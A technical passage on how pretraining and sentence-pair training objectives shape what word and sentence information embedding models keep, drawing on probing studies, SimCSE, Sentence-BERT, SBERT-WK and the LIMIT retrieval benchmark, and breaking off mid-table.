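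With masked language modelling, this information fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. With next-token prediction it kept falling, and with translation it fell much less. A second test, which gave similar results, mixed 1,000 vectors of one word with 9,000 vectors of words easily confused with it and measured how many of the nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

This recovery is possible even though an encoder cannot add information about its input. That limit applies to a whole layer, and a single position can regain information from the others. Voita and colleagues also looked at positions where training had replaced the original word with a random one. From layer to layer, these positions lost information about the random word and gained information about the original. If "my dog is hairy" became "my dog is apple", the fourth vector would gradually lose information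 about "apple" and might gain information about "hairy". The top layers thus predict a word from the context, and the predicted word is usually the visible one because most visible words are correct.

This may be why a probe can still identify many words from an average of BERT's top-layer vectors. It doesn't directly explain why word content in the CLS vector rises again in layer 12, since BERT doesn't predict a word at that position.

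### How much depends on predicting words

If the loss explains BERT's probing scores, a different loss should change them. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT with five tasks and no next-sentence prediction. One task was ordinary masked language modelling, and another was to detect tokens that had changed places or been replaced at random.

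The other three tasks were meant to make little linguistic sense. The model had to predict only the first letter of a masked token, a class computed from the token's spelling, or one of five classes assigned at random. The spelling class was the remainder when the sum of the computer codes for the token's characters was divided by five, which puts "cat" in class 2 and "dog" in class 4.

They then ran nine of the ten probing tasks on the CLS vector of every layer and reported the best layer for each. Some of the results for the largest model, in per cent:

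| Training task | Swapped words | Odd word | Clause inversion | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked word | 86.5 | 61.7 | 65.5 | 88.5 |
| Moved or replaced tokens | 91.3 | 59.6 | 69.2 | 87.8 |
| First letter | 85.0 | 56.5 | 66.5 | 86.0 |
| Spelling class | 82.7 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 88.7 |
| Random class | 68.9 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 72.1 |

The scores are mostly close, except for the random classes. Alajrami and Aletras suspect that training text and model size matter more than the objective, which is a reason not to attribute every probing score to it. A model can learn to detect swapped words without predicting a complete word.

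Still, a model that can guess the hidden word has an advantage on the spelling task too, because a context that makes "dog" likely also makes class 4 likely. The scores also differ in ways one would expect from the training objectives. Training to detect moved tokens gives the best result on swapped words. On the odd-word task, masked language modelling scores 11.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing, while the spelling task scores only 4.0 points above it.

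The results for random classes are harder to explain. If the labels contained no information, training on them should have taught the model nothing about language, yet the model scored well above chance on the probes for swapped words and tense. In a smaller model with eight layers, training on random classes matched or beat masked language modelling on four of the nine probes.

The study did not test word content, so it does not show whether predicting complete words makes words easier to identify. It found that the CLS vector can pick up information without a training task of its own. Other tokens can use this vector in the next layer, so training can indirectly favour storing useful information in it.

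### Next-token prediction

Most of the language models behind current embedding models learned by predicting the next token. Their loss for a text of n tokens is

L_next = −(1/(n − 1)) Σ_t log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

where t runs from 1 to n − 1. Every position now contributes a prediction, but it concerns the following word, and the model can use only the current word and the ones before it. Again, no term depends on an average or on the meaning of the whole sentence. In the experiments of Voita and colleagues, the vectors gradually lost information about the current and previous tokens and gained information about the next one. Larger models may behave less regularly, since Rizwan and colleagues found that token identity partly recovered after the middle layers.

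Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tested what happens when such a model can also use later words. They compared two Llama models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, before and after other researchers had given them access to later words and trained them to predict masked tokens. The test sentences had five words, with the subject second and the object last. A small network predicted from each word's final vector whether the subject or the object was a living thing. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

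| Model | Object, from the first word's vector | Subject, from the last word's vector |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama 1.3B, original | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Llama 1.3B, two-way attention | 85.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 7B, original | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 7B, two-way attention | 90.1 | 89.7 |

The original models scored close to chance on the object because the first word's vector cannot depend on the last word. Two-way attention made the object readable from the first word's vector, but it also made the subject less readable from the last word's vector. Further training to give related texts similar vectors brought both scores above 94%.

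Two-way attention also weakened information about a word's own meaning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and human ratings of word concreteness fell from 0.78 to 0.46. The original model's score was close to BERT's 0.82, although its final vectors had been trained to predict the next word. But concreteness is much coarser than word identity, so the similar scores do not show that the exact word was equally easy to recover from both models' vectors.

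### Attention values and hidden states

The vector that a layer passes on for each token is called a hidden state. Instead of the last hidden state, Zhang and colleagues propose using the vectors that tokens exchange during attention. At each layer, token j supplies a value vector v_j, which is a linear map of its normalised hidden state. Token n then receives

z_n = Σ_j α_{n,j} v_j

where the weights α determine how much it takes from each token. To embed a sentence, Zhang and colleagues average the value vectors over all tokens and several layers, without further training.

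They compared this with other methods on 14 MTEB tasks, including search, clustering, classification and STS. The scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters were:

| Embedding | Average of 14 tasks | STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, last layer | 33.05 | 45.72 |
| Average of hidden states, selected layers | 33.14 | 12.33 |
| Weighted average of hidden states, last layer | 40.46 | 58.01 |
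| Average of attention values, selected layers | 52.25 | 63.03 |
| Last token, with a one-word prompt | 43.55 | 75.32 |
| Last token, combining eight prompts | 50.83 | 76.87 |

Averaging values instead of hidden states raised the overall score by 19 points. The gain was about as large with Qwen3 8B, whose score rose from 32.93 to 51.59, even though its value vectors have only 1,024 numbers and its hidden states have 4,096.

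Zhang and colleagues argue that the values represent how a text could continue better than hidden states do, and that the possible continuations are a good stand-in for the text's meaning. To test this, they split long texts in two and tried to match each beginning with its ending by the similarity of their embeddings. Values worked better than hidden states in the deeper layers, and hidden states were competitive only in the earliest ones.

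The model computes the values from the hidden states, so the values cannot contain information that the hidden states lack. For a single layer, the average value vector is a linear map of the average normalised hidden state, so anything a linear classifier could find in the first, it could also find in the second. The higher scores must come from normalising the hidden states before averaging them and from giving some directions more weight than others, which can change the cosine a lot, as in the three-number example.

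The prompts in the table are another way to get meaning out of a next-token predictor. Each prompt calls for a sentence's meaning "in one word" and stops just before the answer. The last vector is then used to predict a word that sums up the sentence, so the training objective favours a good embedding. On the STS Benchmark, this raised the last token's score from 45.72 to 75.32, well above the average of the values.

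Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of average on pairs of related texts. After this training, the averaged values scored only 3.8 points higher on reranking and 2.0 points higher on STS, and slightly lower on clustering and classification.

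## What training on sentence pairs keeps and discards

Unlike masked language modelling and next-token prediction, sentence-pair training rewards a model for giving similar vectors to two sentences with the same meaning. The model embeds both sentences, and the loss depends on how the two embeddings compare. There are several ways to compare them, and some push the model harder than others to discard a sentence's wording.

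### A classifier over two embeddings

Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. The same network embeds both sentences, which gives the vectors u and v. A classifier then receives u, v and the absolute difference between them at each position, joined end to end:

o = softmax(W (u, v, |u − v|))

For embeddings of 768 numbers, W has 2,304 weights for each of the three labels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Training adjusts W and BERT's weights together. One pass through the data is enough and takes less than 20 minutes. Afterwards W is no longer needed, and users compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which this loss does not use.

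The classifier can ignore any dimension of the embeddings by giving it a weight of zero. In the earlier three-number example, the anchor is (3, 0, 1), the paraphrase (0, 3, 1) and the lexical distractor (3, 0, −1). The absolute differences from the anchor are (3, 3, 0) for the paraphrase and (0, 0, 2) for the distractor. Suppose a simplified classifier has only two labels. Its score for "different meaning" is four times the third difference, minus 4, and its score for "same meaning" is always zero. It then gives the right label a probability of 98% for both pairs, a loss of only about 0.02 per pair. There is therefore little pressure to change the embeddings, although their cosines with the anchor are in the wrong order (0.1 for the paraphrase and 0.8 for the distractor).

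The loss allows this outcome but does not force it, and Sentence-BERT's cosines follow meaning fairly well. Its average rank correlation on seven STS datasets is 74.89, compared with 54.81 for averaged BERT. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* that |u − v| works as an implicit similarity function.

Reimers and Gurevych also describe two losses that measure similarity or distance directly. If people have rated the pairs, training can minimise the squared error between the cosine and the rating. If the data consists of triplets, with an anchor a, a similar sentence p and a dissimilar sentence n, the loss is

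max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

This loss is zero when n is at least 1 farther from the anchor than p is. In the three-number example, it is 4.24 − 2 + 1 = 3.24, so training with it would change the embeddings.

The training data determine which sentences count as similar. In one set of triplets, the anchor a and the positive p came from the same section of a Wikipedia article, and the negative n came from another section. For the anchor "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988", p was about Arnold gaining media attention in 2012 and n was about Arnold playing golf. All three sentences contain his name, so it cannot help distinguish p from n.

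### A contrastive loss

Most later embedding models use a contrastive loss. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give a common version. A batch contains N pairs of related sentences, with embeddings h_i and h_i⁺. The loss for pair i is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) ]

where j runs over all N pairs. This is a softmax over N candidates, and the correct choice is the sentence's own partner. The other candidates are called negatives. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and the smaller it is, the more a difference in cosine matters.

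This loss has no separate weights that could make it ignore a dimension. For embeddings of length 1,

cos(u, v) = 1 − ½ Σ_k (u_k − v_k)²

so any dimension in which two partners differ lowers their cosine. The same is true of any direction in the space, because the squared distance between two vectors doesn't depend on the choice of perpendicular axes. If the softmax gives the true partner a probability p, a small increase in the partners' cosine reduces the loss at a rate of (1 − p)/τ. The loss therefore penalises every difference between partners, in wording or anything else, as long as p is below 1.

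Suppose the paraphrase in the three-number example is the anchor's partner, the distractor is the only other candidate and τ is 0.1. The anchor's cosine is 0.1 with the paraphrase and 0.8 with the distractor, so the loss is 7.0. Multiplying the third number of every vector by 3 changes these cosines to 0.5 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.007.

But a contrastive loss does not have to erase the words. Dividing the first two numbers by ten instead gives an anchor of (0.3, 0, 1) and a paraphrase of (0, 0.3, 1), with a cosine of 0.92. A linear probe can still identify the words by using weights ten times as large, unless the smaller numbers are lost in noise. The pressure also weakens as training succeeds, because the factor 1 − p falls to 0.01 once p reaches 99%.

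Which words an encoder preserves depends on the training pairs, because contrastive training tends to keep what partners share and the negatives (the other sentences in the batch) lack. If a question and its answer both mention Lisbon and the negatives do not, information about "Lisbon" helps to match the pair. Training also tends to shrink differences that are common between partners. If one partner has "doctor" and the other "physician", the loss favours similar vectors for the two words.

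### How the choice of pairs changes the result

In its simplest form, SimCSE pairs each sentence with itself. The network embeds the sentence twice, each time with different dropout, which randomly sets a tenth of certain internal values to zero. The two embeddings therefore differ slightly, but because they come from the same words, the loss does not directly penalise keeping information about those words.

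Gao and colleagues compared this with other kinds of pairs, always starting from BERT. These are rank correlations on the STS Benchmark's development set, multiplied by 100:

| Pairs that training treats as alike | Score |
|---|---|
| A sentence and itself | 82.5 |
| A sentence and a copy with one word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| A sentence and a copy with one word deleted | 75.9 |
| A sentence and a copy with 30% of its words deleted | 68.2 |
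| A sentence and the next sentence | 67.1 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 81.8 |
| Paraphrases made by machine translation | 78.7 |
| Entailment pairs | 84.9 |
| Contradiction pairs | 77.6 |
| Entailment pairs, with contradictions as added negatives | 86.2 |

Deleting a single word lowers the score by 6.6 points. A plausible reason is that the model learns to give a sentence the same embedding with and without the word, even if that word is "not". Gao and colleagues explain the result using alignment, which is the average squared distance between the embeddings of paired sentences, and uniformity, which is how evenly the embeddings spread over the space. Training with deleted words brought paired sentences closer together but spread the embeddings less evenly than training with identical sentences did. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that ignores single words has fewer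 ways to separate sentences.

Entailment pairs gave the best result among the labelled datasets. Gao and colleagues report a word overlap of only 39% between the two sentences of these pairs, compared with 60% for the Quora questions and 55% for the machine-made paraphrases. With fewer shared words, a model has to rely more on meaning to match the pair. Overlap cannot be the only factor, because the machine-made paraphrases share fewer words than the Quora questions and still gave a lower score, even with equal numbers of pairs. Gao and colleagues also point to the quality of the entailment pairs, which people wrote.

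Training that treated a sentence and its contradiction as alike still scored 77.6, higher than training that paired a sentence with a copy missing one word. A sentence and its contradiction are usually about the same topic, so much of the STS score apparently depends on topic. Using contradictions as negatives raised the score from training on entailment pairs by 1.3 points. Contradictions resemble the distractor in the three-number example more than random sentences do, and they keep p from approaching 1 too easily.

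### BERT before and after pair training

STS scores give only indirect evidence of what happens to word information. Wang and Kuo ran the ten probing tasks on BERT and Sentence-BERT, with the same small network as the readout, and Sentence-BERT did consistently worse. They suggested that its training makes it focus on the similarity of sentence pairs, while the probing tasks test word-level information or the inner structure of a sentence.

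Averaged BERT is the fairest comparison for Sentence-BERT, because both average their token vectors and produce embeddings of 768 numbers. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Averaged BERT scores higher than always choosing the most common answer would, and the fifth column gives the share of that lead lost with training on sentence pairs.

| Task | BERT, average | Sentence-BERT | Change | Share of lead lost | BERT, CLS vector |
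|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of main phrases | 73.73 | 61.49 | −12.2 | 18% | 75.93 |
| Swapped words | 88.80 | 77.93 | −10.9 | 28% | 86.41 |
| Sentence length | 84.08 | 75.55 | −8.5 | 13% | 68.05 |
| Clause inversion | 72.59 | 65.34 | −7.3 | 32% | 74.32 |
| Subject number | 85.82 | 79.76 | −6.1 | 17% | 83.36 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 40.08 | 35.56 | −4.5 | 20% | 34.65 |
| Object number | 82.53 | 78.40 | −4.1 | 13% | 78.56 |
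| Odd word | 66.76 | 62.85 | −3.9 | 23% | 64.87 |
| Word content | 61.11 | 58.91 | −2.2 | 4% | 50.15 |
| Tense | 88.74 | 87.32 | −1.4 | 4% | 88.81 |

All ten scores fall, as Wang and Kuo say, but word content is among the least affected. If pair training discarded word-level information in general, the word-content score should have dropped much more. The largest losses are in the scores for a sentence's main phrases, the order of its words and clauses, and its length. These losses make sense for entailment data, because a sentence and something that follows from it often differ in length and construction, which makes these properties a poor guide to the label.

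The scores therefore fit the second half of Wang and Kuo's explanation, about the inner structure of sentences, much better than the first. But they come from only one trained model and one readout, and logistic regression might show a larger or smaller fall in word content.

Sentence-BERT scores 8.8 points higher than BERT's CLS vector on word content, and it also scores higher on sentence length and slightly higher on tree depth. So Wang and Kuo's "consistently" holds only for the comparison with averaged BERT.

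### Entailment and translation

Conneau and colleagues' experiments with the BiLSTM provide a similar test with logistic regression as the readout for word content. Their entailment training also gives two embeddings to a classifier that has to predict the label. They kept the fastText word vectors fixed, so training could change only how the network combined them. Conneau and colleagues also tested the untrained network, which makes it possible to see what each kind of training changed. These are the changes in points for the BiLSTM with max pooling:

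| Task | After entailment training | After training to translate into French |
|---|---|---|
| Word content | −1.5 | −30.5 |
| Odd word | −11.2 | −0.1 |
| Swapped words | −5.5 | +3.1 |
| Subject number | −5.1 | +4.5 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | −4.6 | +5.5 |
| Tense | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| Sentence length | −1.6 | +6.8 |
| Object number | −1.6 | +7.2 |
| Clause inversion | −1.5 | +7.1 |
| Pattern of main phrases | −1.3 | +10.1 |

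Entailment training lowers all ten scores, as pair training did for BERT, and word content is again among the least affected. Translation training makes most grammatical properties easier to recover from the encoding, but makes words much harder to recover. A translation model has to get tense, number and word order right in the new language, whereas an entailment classifier can often choose the right label without them.

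The high word-content score after entailment training is mostly a legacy of the untrained network. The other two networks show this more clearly:

| Network | Word content, untrained | After entailment | After translation, three languages | Accuracy on entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, max pooling | 88.8 | 87.3 | 56.0–58.3 | 85.3 |
| BiLSTM, last states | 43.8 | 47.3 | 52.6–55.6 | 84.0 |
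| Convolutional | 17.1 | 29.2 | 41.3–51.5 | 83.5 |

The three networks are almost equally good at entailment, though their word-content scores range from 29.2% to 87.3%. The classifier's loss evidently does not determine how easily words can be found in the embedding. After entailment training, the networks' word-content scores are in the same order as before and still far apart. After translation training, all nine encoders score between 41% and 58%, whether the untrained network scored 17% or 89%.

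Conneau and colleagues tracked the scores during training and found that word-content scores rose with every pass through the translation data after the first. The max-pooled network must therefore have fallen below its final score of about 58% during the first pass and then recovered part of the loss.

### Why changes in probe scores need care

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular task, can change a probe score without adding or removing any information. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on tasks such as judging grammar and film reviews in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020). They trained linear probes on every layer to detect swapped words, odd words and inverted clauses, using both the CLS vector and the average of the token vectors.

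Fine-tuning BERT to judge grammar improved the detection of swapped words in its upper six layers by 4.7 points with the CLS vector, but by only 1.5 points with the average of the token vectors. In all three models, the fine-tuned CLS vector was rarely better than the average from the original model. Mosbach and colleagues examined attention in RoBERTa, another of the three, and found that after fine-tuning the CLS token attended to more of the sentence in the last three layers. Part of the improvement therefore came from collecting information that was already in the other tokens' vectors.

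Sentence-BERT scores 8.8 points higher on word content than BERT's CLS vector, probably because it averages token vectors. Averaged BERT scores higher than both, so Sentence-BERT's lead isn't evidence that pair training made words easier to find.

Falling scores are ambiguous too. Training on film reviews lowered the detection of swapped words by 4.6 points with BERT's CLS vector and by 3.2 with the average of its token vectors. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information was gone or no longer linearly readable. Sentence-BERT's fall from 88.8% to 77.9% on swapped words is similarly unclear. The information may be gone, or it may no longer be readable by the small network used as the probe.

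Fine-tuning can also make information easier to find. Contrastive training did this for the bidirectional Llama models that Feng and colleagues tested, perhaps because it rewarded spreading information about the whole sentence to every token.

### Which words gain weight

A single word-content score cannot show whether pair training treats all words alike. Kurita and colleagues measured how much each word contributes to a sentence's embedding. Their main method, integrated gradients, starts with every word replaced by a padding token and moves gradually to the real sentence, adding up how strongly each word's vector changes the embedding along the way. They scaled the resulting word weights to average 1 in every sentence.

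They compared these weights with the words' information gain,

KL(w) = Σ_x P(x | w) log [P(x | w) / P(x)]

where P(x) is how common a word x is overall and P(x | w) is how common it is in sentences that contain w. Knowing that a sentence contains "the" reveals little about its other words, so the information gain is small. Knowing that it contains "guitar" makes "playing" more likely and "parliament" less likely, so the gain is larger.

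Kurita and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why contrastive training should favour words with a high information gain. They consider an encoder that averages word vectors and learns to tell whether two sentences are identical or a random pair. It uses the dot product of the embeddings, which for sentences of n words is the average over all pairs of words:

s · s′ = (1/n²) Σ_w Σ_w′ w · w′

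If σ is the function that turns this score into a probability, then

σ(s · s′) ≥ Π_w Π_w′ σ(w · w′)^(1/n²)

because the logarithm of σ is concave. The right-hand side leads to a lower bound on the training objective, in which the model in effect has to tell whether two words came from the same sentence. This is the task of word2vec, with the sentence as the context. An earlier result for word2vec then gives

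½‖w‖² ≈ KL(w)

so the more informative words have longer vectors and contribute more to the average. The argument has important gaps. It describes the maximum of a lower bound, which need not be the maximum of the actual objective. It also uses dot products instead of cosines and ignores the way a transformer changes word vectors in context.

Experiments on 3,000 sentences from the STS Benchmark partly support the theory. The table gives the share of the variation in word weights that a straight line in KL(w) explains, and the slope of that line:

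| Original model → trained encoder | Variation explained | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS → SimCSE, sentence paired with itself | 0.0% → 32.4% | 0.00 → 0.17 |
| BERT, average → Sentence-BERT | 24.4% → 22.9% | 0.08 → 0.16 |
| RoBERTa, average → Sentence-RoBERTa | 4.2% → 31.4% | 0.06 → 0.24 |
| MPNet, average → all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6% → 21.6% | −0.03 → 0.21 |

In most cases, training creates a relationship between a word's weight and its information gain that was weak or absent before. The exception is averaged BERT, whose weights already followed information gain about as closely as Sentence-BERT's do, and training only made the differences between words larger. Even after training, the fitted line explains at most about a third of the variation in these rows, so much of a word's weight depends on something else. In the example sentences, SimCSE increased the weight of words like "guitar",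 "horse" and "child" and reduced that of "is" and the full stop.

Such weighting could help to explain why word-content scores hardly fall. Take a 15-word sentence whose five most informative words have a weight of 2 and whose other ten have a weight of 0.5, so that the average is still 1. For random vectors with d numbers, the signal-to-noise ratio for word i becomes

α_i √d / √(Σ_j α_j²)

where α_i is the word's weight. With 300 numbers, equal weights give a ratio of about 4.5 for every word. The unequal weights raise it to 7.3 for the five informative words and lower it to 1.8 for the other ten. Since the word-content task leaves out the most common words, it would register the gain and miss the loss.

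### Nouns count more than their roles

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, tested which shared words make two embeddings similar. They built sentences from templates, so that they could change one part at a time, and used linear regression to estimate how much each shared part raises the cosine. They tested two encoders trained on more than a billion pairs, including Reddit conversations and duplicate questions, along with averaged BERT. The results for simple sentences like "The cat quickly vanishes." are in standard deviations of the cosine:

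| Shared part | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-distilroberta-v1 | BERT, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Final punctuation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

"A cat slowly appears!" shares only its subject with "The cat quickly vanishes.", while "The dog quickly vanishes." differs from that sentence only in its subject. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the regression adds 2.26 for the shared subject and 1.38 for the four other parts together, so the sentence about the cat should be closer. For averaged BERT, it adds 1.27 for the subject and 2.24 for the other parts, so the sentence about the dog should be closer.

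Who does what to whom has little effect on how close two sentences are. In sentences with a subject and an object, sharing both nouns in the same roles added 2.98 for all-mpnet-base-v2, and sharing them with the roles swapped added 2.85. "The robot quickly chases the artist" is therefore almost as close to "The artist quickly chases the robot" as to a sentence with the same nouns in the same roles. For averaged BERT the difference was also small, 1.60 against 1.39, so pair training did not create this weakness. It increased the effect of sharing nouns without making their roles matter much.

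To check whether the encoders favour nouns or just subjects and objects, Nikolaev and Padó used sentences like "Abandoning the plan is a big mistake", where the subject starts with a verb form and the predicate is a noun. For all-mpnet-base-v2, sharing the noun in the predicate counted for 0.99 and sharing the verb form for 0.82. The object counted for 1.01 when it was a noun but 0.44 when it was a pronoun. Nouns still counted for more, but by a smaller margin than in the simple sentences.

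The preference was weaker in sentences with three nouns, such as "The cat happily shows the dog to the rat", where sharing the adverb raised similarity about as much as sharing one more noun. The simple sentences used "quickly" and "slowly", whose vectors may be so similar that exchanging them changes little. Nikolaev and Padó got similar results overall when they repeated the experiments with other words, but they did not test synonyms, so they cannot separate sensitivity to a word from sensitivity to its meaning.

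They attribute the preference for nouns to the training data rather than the type of network. Related questions and comments tend to mention the same people and things, while what is said about them varies. They did not test this explanation by changing the data, but it is consistent with how the contrastive loss works. Random negatives rarely contain the same nouns in different roles, so a model can usually pick the matching sentence by its nouns. The explanation is also consistent with Sentence-BERT's low score on swapped words, although that model learned from entailment pairs with a different loss.

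### When simple word matching fails

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, found that embedding models can fail badly at finding a text that mentions a particular thing. If pair training strengthens informative nouns, the models should be good at this. The paper's dataset, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short documents, each naming a person and listing fewer than 50 things that person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", and exactly two documents answer each one.

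The researchers tested then-leading models, including Qwen3 Embedding and Google's Gemini Embeddings, which represented each text with 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The models struggled to place 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results. BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, was nearly perfect. With only 46 documents, the best embedding model found less than 60% of the right ones in its first two results. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly.

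Weller and colleagues mainly blame the size of the embeddings. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n there is a query whose dot product with each document in the set is at least 2γ higher than with any document outside it. For vectors of length 1 with d numbers, they prove that

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives the result. A model with a fixed embedding size thus cannot separate every possible set of documents once there are enough of them.

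This limit is real, but it does not explain the failures on LIMIT. For pairs drawn from 46 documents, with γ = 0.1, the formula requires only three dimensions. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without text, 12 dimensions were enough. Extrapolating from such experiments, they estimate that 512 dimensions could separate all pairs among 500,000 documents, ten times as many as LIMIT contains. They acknowledge that the results on the small version suggest other weaknesses.

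The earlier estimate for averages of random vectors supports the same conclusion. Suppose each of the 1,850 things in LIMIT has a random vector with 1,024 numbers, and a person is represented by the average of 50 of them. The signal-to-noise ratio is then √(1,024/50), or about 4.5. A document has to score about 2.9 times the typical noise to rank in the top 100 of 50,000, and the right documents would do so around 95% of the time. An encoder that knows nothing about language should therefore do far better on this task than the trained models did.

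Unfamiliar material is not the main problem either. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned one embedding model on similar documents and queries about other things, but the share of relevant documents that appeared in its first ten results rose only from near zero to at most 2.8%. Training on the test queries themselves worked, but it let the model memorise the answers.

One possible cause is that the documents are so similar. Each lists one person's tastes, so an embedding that captures this gist has to separate the documents by small differences between long lists. Ordinary training pairs seldom require such fine distinctions, and the low score after fine-tuning suggests that the model doesn't easily learn to make them, at least with the amount of training in that experiment. The test also uses only the similarity between a query and a document, so a trained probe might still find "Hawaiian pizza"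 in the document's embedding.

BM25 has the opposite weakness. When Weller and colleagues replaced the names of things in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

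## Keeping word content and sentence meaning in one vector

An encoder that preserved words without letting them dominate similarity could find both exact words, as BM25 does, and synonyms, which BM25 misses. The geometry of vectors allows for such an encoder. Suppose an embedding of length 1 stores meaning and words in separate dimensions, and the words take up a share ε of its squared length. The cosine between two such embeddings is

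cos(u, v) = (1 − ε) cos_meaning + ε cos_words

where cos_meaning compares only the meaning dimensions and cos_words only the word dimensions. If ε is 0.1, shared words can add at most 0.1 to the cosine. As in the three-number example, a linear probe could still find the words.

Whether training produces vectors that hold both word content and sentence meaning is a separate question. Researchers have tried combining layers, losses and kinds of training data. The results depend largely on whether training for both has to change the same weights.

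### Combining layers

Wang and Kuo's encoder, SBERT-WK, changes only how a trained Sentence-BERT pools its word vectors, so it needs no further training. Sentence-BERT averages the word vectors from its last layer. SBERT-WK also uses each word's vectors from earlier layers, except the first three.

It first merges each word's vectors into one. Let v_i be the word's vector in layer i. The alignment score is its average cosine with the vectors from the m layers below and the m layers above, where m is normally 2:

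β_i = (1/2m) Σ_j cos(v_i, v_j)

A vector that closely matches its neighbours adds little, so the alignment weight is the inverse, a_i = K_a / β_i. The novelty weight measures how much of v_i is missing from the neighbouring layers. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the neighbours' vectors, then UUᵀv_i is the part of v_i that one could build from them, and

n_i = K_n ‖v_i − UUᵀv_i‖ / ‖v_i‖

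The constants K_a and K_n make each set of weights add up to 1 across the layers. The merged vector for the word is

v̂ = Σ_i (ω a_i + (1 − ω) n_i) v_i

with ω = 0.5. Suppose the neighbouring layers all give a word the vector (1, 0), while layer i gives it (3, 4). The average cosine is 0.6, so before scaling the alignment weight is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the novelty weight is 4/5. A layer that agreed exactly with its neighbours would get 1 and 0.

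The next step weights the words. For each word, SBERT-WK computes the cosines between its vectors in consecutive layers and takes their variance, σ². The sentence embedding is

s = Σ_w (σ_w² / Σ_k σ_k²) v̂_w

so words whose vectors change unevenly from layer to layer count for more. In Sentence-BERT, these tend to be words like "guitar" and "camera", while "can" and "would" have a low variance. The variance is only a rough guide to how informative a word is, since its rank correlation with the word's rarity across texts is 0.21.

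These are the results for encoders with 768 numbers per embedding. The similarity figure is an average Pearson correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Averaged BERT | Sentence-BERT | SBERT-WK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word content | 61.11 | 58.91 | 77.50 |
| Sentence length | 84.08 | 75.55 | 92.40 |
| Pattern of main phrases | 73.73 | 61.49 | 79.20 |
| Swapped words | 88.80 | 77.93 | 87.87 |
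| Seven similarity datasets | 61.5 | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| Eight transfer tasks | 85.1 | 86.0 | 87.9 |

Word content became much easier to recover from the vector, and similarity scores also improved. All three word-content scores appear to come from the same small network, so they should be comparable even though Wang and Kuo's table mixes readouts elsewhere. Trained readouts do not explain the similarity gain, because the average rose from 69.9 to 73.0 on the five datasets scored by cosine, which needs no training.

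SBERT-WK scores higher than Sentence-BERT on all ten probes and higher than averaged BERT on seven. It computes its embeddings entirely from Sentence-BERT's internal vectors, so the network must still contain the information these probes test for after pair training. Much of it was evidently still readable in earlier layers.

Wang and Kuo also tested the parts of the method separately, on six of the similarity datasets:

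| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 70.65 |
| Word weights, last layer only | 71.20 |
| Alignment weights | 72.51 |
| Word weights, plain average of layers | 72.85 |
| Novelty weights | 73.14 |
| Full SBERT-WK | 74.21 |

Word weights add only 0.55 points when applied to the last layer, but 2.20 when applied to an average of the layers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using several layers. (The table labels the alignment and novelty rows with values of ω that contradict the formula, so these two scores may be the wrong way round.)

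There is no such breakdown for word content. Some of the gain probably came from the earlier layers, because Jawahar and colleagues found that words and sentence length are both easier to recover there, and the sentence length score also rose by almost 17 points. The word weights may also have helped by giving mid-frequency words a larger share of the embedding.

A simpler way to combine layers is to join their vectors end to end. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* did this with the top and bottom layers of a BERT fine-tuned on entailment data. Scores for surface information, which covers word content and sentence length, rose from 61.1% to 89.4% of the best score in their comparison, and scores for semantic similarity rose from 97.6% to 98.5% of the best in theirs.

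The joined vector has twice as many dimensions, so the gain in surface information is less surprising. If the two parts of each joined vector have equal norms, the cosine of the joined vectors is the average of the two separate cosines, as in the formula above with ε = 0.5.

### Adding word prediction to the loss

Gao and colleagues worried that contrastive training would make SimCSE forget what BERT had learned about individual tokens. They therefore tried adding BERT's original training task to the contrastive loss ℓ:

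L = ℓ + λ L_MLM

The parameter λ sets how much the word prediction counts. These are the results on development data:

| λ | STS Benchmark | Average of transfer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no MLM) | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.01 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
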